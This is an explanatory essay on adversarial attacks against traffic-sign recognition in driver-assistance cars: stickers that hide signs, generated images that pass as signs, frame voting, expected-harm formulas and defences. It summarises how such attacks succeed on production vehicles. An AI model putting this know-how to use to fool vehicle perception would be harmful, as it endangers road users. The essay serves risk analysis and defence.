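The test's low speed probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The team drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park it used, and started about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took more than 20 seconds, while a car at 35 mph covers the same distance in about three seconds. In this illustration, the car has one independent chance per second to detect a sign, stickers hide a real sign at 90% of those chances, and the car detects a fake sign at 10% of them.

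| Speed | Time to cover 50 m | Hiding attack succeeds | Fake sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 22 s | 9% | 91% |
| 25 mph | 4.5 s | 62% | 38% |
| 35 mph | 3.2 s | 71% | 29% |

The same sticker is in view throughout, so the chances are not really independent and the true effect of speed is probably smaller. Still, driving slowly makes it easier for the car to detect a hidden sign and easier for an attacker to fool it with a fake one. The 6.67% is therefore a poor estimate of the same stickers' effect at normal speeds.

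### Fake signs disguised as advertisements

A later trial of fake signs had far more success. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to software. In tests with two types of sign, the pictures fooled the sign recognition of production vehicles from two leading brands in 97% of attempts. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, so this is not an independent check on it.

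Memory would make such a high rate easier to achieve. Wang and colleagues had found the same advantage for fake signs on unfamiliar research models, where they estimated that Zhao's attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time with fake stop signs and 12.4% of the time when hiding real ones.

The Burger King sign and the "coop" flags are natural counterparts, in which software mistook a logo for a sign or a light though nobody had designed the logo to cause the error. Those errors depended on a hill or a breeze, whereas Ma and colleagues could produce theirs almost every time. Among these trials, this is the clearest case of an attacker making a familiar error much more frequent. A driver would notice if the car braked, but would see only an advertisement or some graffiti.

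Ma and colleagues point out that their pictures could appear on a billboard, a vehicle or a T-shirt, so an attacker would not have to touch a traffic sign. Records of sign vandalism would not include such an attack.

The results also suggest that memory gives attackers more reason to create false signs than to hide real ones. This is probably an improvement, because missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. A false high speed limit would be an exception if the cruise control followed it.

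### The failures that go unpublished

Successful attacks make better papers than failed ones, so the published trials probably exaggerate how often attacks work. Suppose ten teams each attack a different car, and each attack has a 10% chance of working. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only the successful teams publish, every published trial will show an attack that worked, even though most such attacks fail.

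Jia's attack fits this pattern. The original study reported that it worked on one unidentified commercial car, but it later failed in all ten combinations on the four cars. According to Wang and colleagues, the two earlier studies of this kind that used a commercial car tried each attack only once. Their own study is unusual because most of its results are failures, and it is the best reason to doubt that an attack that works on one car will work on another.

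The researchers also chose where and when to test and, with good reason, used quiet roads and car parks. These places lack the traffic, clutter and competing signs that might defeat an attack or make it more dangerous, so the success rates in these trials cannot be compared directly with error rates from ordinary driving.

Most of the cars are also old. Keen Lab tested software from 2018, McAfee tested Teslas from 2016, and the billboard trial dates from 2020. None of the trials set out to test driver assistance built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Such a model might recognise that a stop sign is part of an advertisement, but it might also respond to misleading words that older software would ignore.

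Manufacturers could fill some of these gaps, because researchers usually tell them about an attack before publishing it. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras could handle the altered signs. Outsiders can check that claim against little more than McAfee's brief test of one newer car.

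## Natural error rates and worst-case attackers as two models of risk

Attackers would have to alter a great many signs across a country to cause as many errors as driver-assistance systems already make by accident. But a single altered sign could multiply the errors at one junction several hundred times. Attacks therefore look less serious in a model that averages over ordinary driving than in a worst-case model, which assumes that an attacker picks the most harmful input.

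### Easier ways to attack a stop sign

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make software err. Many studies let the attacker change an image only slightly, and an altered stop sign is a common illustration. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers have no reason to accept that restriction. Detectors already miss some unaltered stop signs. Wind blows signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works on every car, in any light and from any angle.

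An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the system to make a mistake. If a car misreads one sign in ten, this attacker succeeds at one sign in ten. If a defence against subtle changes makes ordinary errors more common, it therefore helps this attacker.

With driver assistance, the driver has to cope with a missing sign. A driver can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but not one that is lying in the grass. The cruder attack, knocking the sign down, is therefore more dangerous to each passing car than putting stickers on it.

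A subtle change may last longer, though. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may benefit from a change that people are slow to detect. Suppose 20,000 vehicles a day pass a stop sign, and 5,000 of them have driver assistance that reads such signs. Removing the sign affects all 20,000. Stickers that fool half the assisted cars cause 2,500 errors a day, so they must stay up for eight days to affect as many vehicles as one day without the sign. If nine out of ten assisted drivers notice the error and stop anyway, the stickers must stay up for 80 days. That is possible if a crew replaces a missing sign within a day but ignores a sticker for months. But people do not always report even a missing sign, as the Florida case showed.

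An attacker may also want a particular error. Removing a sign can only make a car miss it, while McAfee's piece of tape made a camera read 35 as 85. Anyone could print a false 85 sign instead, but human drivers would see the false limit too.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, uses a separate subsection to disagree with part of its argument. He thinks that for security, the total number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. To cause the errors described earlier, an attacker could easily put tape on a sign but could not arrange for a low yellow moon to appear at the end of a road.

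### Attacks on a moving camera

A car's camera photographs a sign from many distances and angles, and an altered sign may cause a misreading from only some of them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested this with a widely used object detector in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away.

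With one attack method, the detector found 29% of the altered signs at the shorter distance and 65% of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect there. The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would usually give the right answer.

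The results at 1.5 metres are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. Greater distance also didn't always make attacks less effective. A coarser pattern, designed against a different recognition model, reduced detection from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance and from 30% to 7% at the longer one. An attacker may therefore be able to choose a pattern that suits the distance.

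Voting over several frames also works better against random errors than against consistent ones. If a system misreads each frame with an independent probability of 30%, a majority vote over nine frames is wrong about 10% of the time, but it is always wrong if a pattern fools the system in every frame. Lu and colleagues found natural errors "quite random" and adversarial effects "quite consistent". However, natural errors with a lasting cause, such as snow on a sign, are also consistent.

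Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could design a pattern that works from most viewpoints. In a follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they reported that another group's altered signs did not fool two standard detectors. Attackers' methods have since improved. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews a technique called *expectation over transformation*, in which the attacker designs a pattern to work on average over many simulated views.

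The trials on production cars suggest that a car's movement protects it better against attacks that hide real signs than against false signs, because a car that remembers signs needs to detect one only once, whether the sign is real or false.

### Errors in noise and errors by design

If natural and deliberate errors have the same cause, reducing one should also reduce the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found a close connection between the two in image classifiers (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). They added random noise to a picture and measured how often the classifier got it wrong. They then searched for the smallest deliberate change that would cause a mistake.

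In the simplest kind of classifier, a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors. If noise of strength σ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the noise typically moves it 0.1 · √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture, but it lies in one particular direction, which random noise almost never takes.

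Real networks have more complicated boundaries, but most results were close to this prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that a classifier that fails in random noise will not be secure against an attacker. This supports part of the deflationary argument, because it makes adversarial examples look like ordinary weaknesses that somebody has searched for.

The same formula also shows why reducing average errors may do little to stop an attacker.

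| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Making errors in noise 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the size of the change an attacker needs. So a manufacturer could make natural errors so rare that drivers hardly ever saw one and still leave its cars vulnerable to a small designed change.

The two kinds of error may also look different to people. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between classes. Ordinary errors tended to lie close to that boundary, where people also find the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only changes that kept the picture realistic for the task, adversarial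 errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary errors.

Neither study used road signs or stickers, so the numbers do not apply directly to cars. If the pattern is similar on the road, a sign that a car misreads naturally will often be hard for the driver to read too, but a deliberately altered sign may be easy for the driver to read. An attentive driver could then correct the car, but nothing about the look of the road would warn an inattentive driver that the car was likely to fail.

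### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers generally prefer simple tactics. A gradient shows how the software's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and researchers often use it to design attacks. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no evidence in the AI Incident Database of a real incident caused by an adversarial example.

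They then turned to phishing websites, where there are plenty of real attackers. A security company supplied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. The team also looked at a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise.

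This evidence covers only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it misses any page that made the detector confident it was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion, still cites the team's finding of no concrete evidence for such an attack, but adds no new search.

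Lists of real-world attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them. The same is true of the trials on production cars.

Attackers' preference for simple methods may not protect cars for long, because once a researcher has found a pattern that works, others need only a printer or, in McAfee's case, a piece of tape to copy it. Even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right, their argument concerns the method of attack, and people who never compute a gradient can still cover a sign or put up a false one.

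### Failures that affect many cars at once

One objection to the deflationary argument is that a single attack may work on every car with the same software. This is an advantage for the attacker, but natural failures can also affect many cars at once. Every car on a road faces the same low sun, and seven Waymo robotaxis drove into lane closures on the same day. A faulty software update can give every car that installs it the same new error.

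A power cut in San Francisco caused a much larger shared failure. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off about a third of the city, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily stopped the service.

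City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand. If all the long stops were at dark signals, the cars made roughly one for every four or five signals they crossed, but gridlock probably caused some of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

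The cars recognised an unusual situation, asked for help and overloaded the people meant to provide it. They do not seem to have misread the signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car with driver assistance has somebody at the wheel who can decide what to do.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts. That fixes one cause of shared failures but not others. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

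Attacks differ from accidents because the attacker chooses the place, time and error, not because the failures are correlated. A power cut darkens the signals at dangerous and harmless junctions alike, whereas an attacker can pick a junction with fast cross traffic and a poor view. Accidents can still happen at the worst time, as when the San Francisco fire darkened the signals and brought out the fire engines. A failure across a whole fleet is obvious within hours, but an attack on one sign might look like a few more ordinary errors in the manufacturer's data.

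### Averaging over a fleet

A simple formula puts natural and deliberate errors on the same scale:

expected harm = N · [p · h + f · s · (1 − p) · H].

N is the number of signs the cars pass, p is the natural error rate, f is the share of signs attacked, and s is the probability that an attack works. The average harm is h for a natural error and H for an induced one. The factor (1 − p) is needed because an attack adds an error only if the car would otherwise have read the sign correctly.

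For illustration, let p = 0.1, f = 1 in 100,000 and s = 1. The natural error rate, p, is close to the best car's failure rate at speed-limit changes in Thatcham's road test. The value of f is invented, because records of tampering don't show how often anyone attacks a sign to fool a car. Setting s to 1 favors the attacker, since most sign-hiding attacks on recent cars failed.

Out of every million signs, the cars then misread 100,000 by accident and nine because of an attack. The two terms are equal when

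H / h = p / (f · s · (1 − p)),

so an induced error would have to be about 11,000 times as harmful as a natural one for attacks to cause as much harm in total. Changing the inputs changes this number greatly.

| Natural error rate (p) | Share of signs attacked (f) | Attack success (s) | Harm ratio at which the totals match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 11,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 111,000 |
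| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 111 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1,010 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 100 |

Better sign recognition makes attacks a larger share of the remaining risk, even if attackers do nothing new. If manufacturers cut natural errors from 10% to 0.1%, the required ratio falls from 11,000 to 100. The total risk still falls, because cars make far fewer errors.

A ratio of 11,000 is plausible if most natural errors are wrong numbers on a dashboard and most induced errors are missed stop signs, but that compares different signs. It is fairer to calculate the ratio for stop signs alone, because a car that misses one is in much the same danger whether mud or a sticker hid it. If cars naturally miss 1% of stop signs, induced misses would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful on average. The attacker would have to achieve that by choosing particularly dangerous junctions or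 times.

Choosing busy roads also makes f larger than a count of altered signs suggests. Suppose 50 assisted cars pass an average sign each day, but attackers choose signs passed by 5,000. If they alter one sign in 100,000, about one in 1,000 sign readings involves an altered sign, and the required ratio falls from 11,000 to 111. Vandals in Utah, however, tended to choose quiet roads.

### Attacking one junction

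The picture changes if the attacker has already chosen a target. Take a stop sign at a junction that 5,000 assisted cars pass each day. Suppose that the sign is clean and easy to see, so the natural error rate is only 0.1%, and that an attack works half the time. The cars normally make five errors a day. With the attack they make

5,000 · [0.001 + 0.5 · (1 − 0.001)] ≈ 2,500.

All these inputs are illustrative too, and the increase depends heavily on them.

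| Natural error rate | Attack success | Errors a day without the attack | Errors a day with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 5 | About 2,500 | 500 times |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5 | About 255 | 51 times |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5 | About 55 | 11 times |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 2,750 | 5.5 times |
| 10% | 5% | 500 | 725 | 1.45 times |

The attack makes the most difference where cars normally read the sign well. Drivers there have also had little reason to expect a mistake. Even an attack that works 1% of the time multiplies errors by 11, although it would look like a failure in most trials.

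A success rate of 50% could mean that half the cars miss the sign on every trip, rather than that every car has an even chance of missing it. In the trial on four cars, each sticker either worked on a given car every time or never worked on it. If this junction were the same, regular commuters in the affected cars would notice by the second or third day and might start braking themselves or complain to the manufacturer, but visitors would have no such warning.

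Most of the 2,500 errors would not cause a crash. If drivers caught 99% of them in time, 25 cars a day would still run the stop sign, compared with one every 20 days without the attack.

The increase would be much harder to see in national figures. If assisted cars pass 100 million signs a day with the same natural error rate, they make 100,000 errors. The attacked junction adds about 2.5% to that number, so it would take about forty such junctions to double it.

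The two calculations can also be combined by asking how likely an attack on this junction is. Suppose that an attack would last 60 days before somebody removed the stickers, and would therefore cause about 150,000 extra errors. The natural errors there add up to 1,825 a year. If the annual chance of an attack is q, the expected numbers are equal when

q = 1,825 / 150,000 ≈ 1.2%.

A rate of 1.2% a year is almost certainly far too high for an ordinary junction, so a road agency should worry more about dirt, glare and overgrown trees there than about attacks. The rate might be too low for a junction outside the headquarters of a company that somebody has threatened.

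Averages are therefore better for setting priorities across a fleet or a road network. A manufacturer can use them to decide which software error to fix first, and an agency can use them to decide which signs to clean. The worst-case model is more useful for protecting a chosen target, or for checking whether one cheap design could fool millions of cars. It is not enough to set a budget, because there is always a worse attack to protect against, and no amount of spending would let a camera read a stop sign covered by a bag.

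Goodfellow similarly argues that designers testing a system should estimate the conditions in which it will operate. He considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

### Defences against accidents and attacks

Some defences reduce both kinds of error, while others help with only one.

| Defence | Against natural misreadings | Against deliberate attacks |
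|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date map of signs | Supplies a sign hidden by snow | Supplies a sign that somebody has covered or removed |
| Comparing several frames | Removes brief errors | Stops attacks that work from only a few viewpoints |
| Rejecting speed limits that do not exist locally | Removes some wrong numbers | Stops only attacks that produce such numbers |
| Asking the driver before accelerating to a new limit | Gives the driver a chance to correct an error | The same |
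| Checking that the driver is watching the road | Makes correction more likely | The same |
| Collecting reports of signs that cars often misread | Finds dirty or badly placed signs | Finds altered signs |
| Brighter lane lines and flicker-free electronic signs | Makes misses less likely | Has little effect on false signs and lines |
| Trying a software update on a few cars first | Limits the spread of new faults | Has little effect |
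| Training against a known sticker design | May help or do harm | Makes that design less effective |
| Guarding a particular junction | Has little effect | Deters an attacker or shortens the attack |

Most of the measures that help against both natural errors and deliberate attacks act after the camera has made a mistake, or bring in information from other sources. They don't depend on knowing whether mud or an attacker caused the error. They also work against crude attacks, which a better image classifier cannot always stop. But a map can be out of date, and drivers tire of confirming every change.

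Training the classifier to resist attacks is a less certain choice. In *adversarial training*, engineers generate images that fool the classifier and train it to label them correctly. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog. It improved average accuracy, which suggests that it can also help with natural errors. But on images with a severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained classifier was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. It also did worse on foggy images. A manufacturer that judged this defence only by average accuracy could make its cars worse at reading faded signs or driving in mist.

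Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example in which a defence made a classifier less accurate on ordinary images but more accurate on attacked ones. If both kinds of error did equal harm, the defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure comes from one classifier and one method of attack, so it is not a general threshold. If it did apply to road signs, and attackers had altered one sign in 100,000, an error caused by an attack would have to be about 7,600 times as harmful as a natural one to justify the defence.
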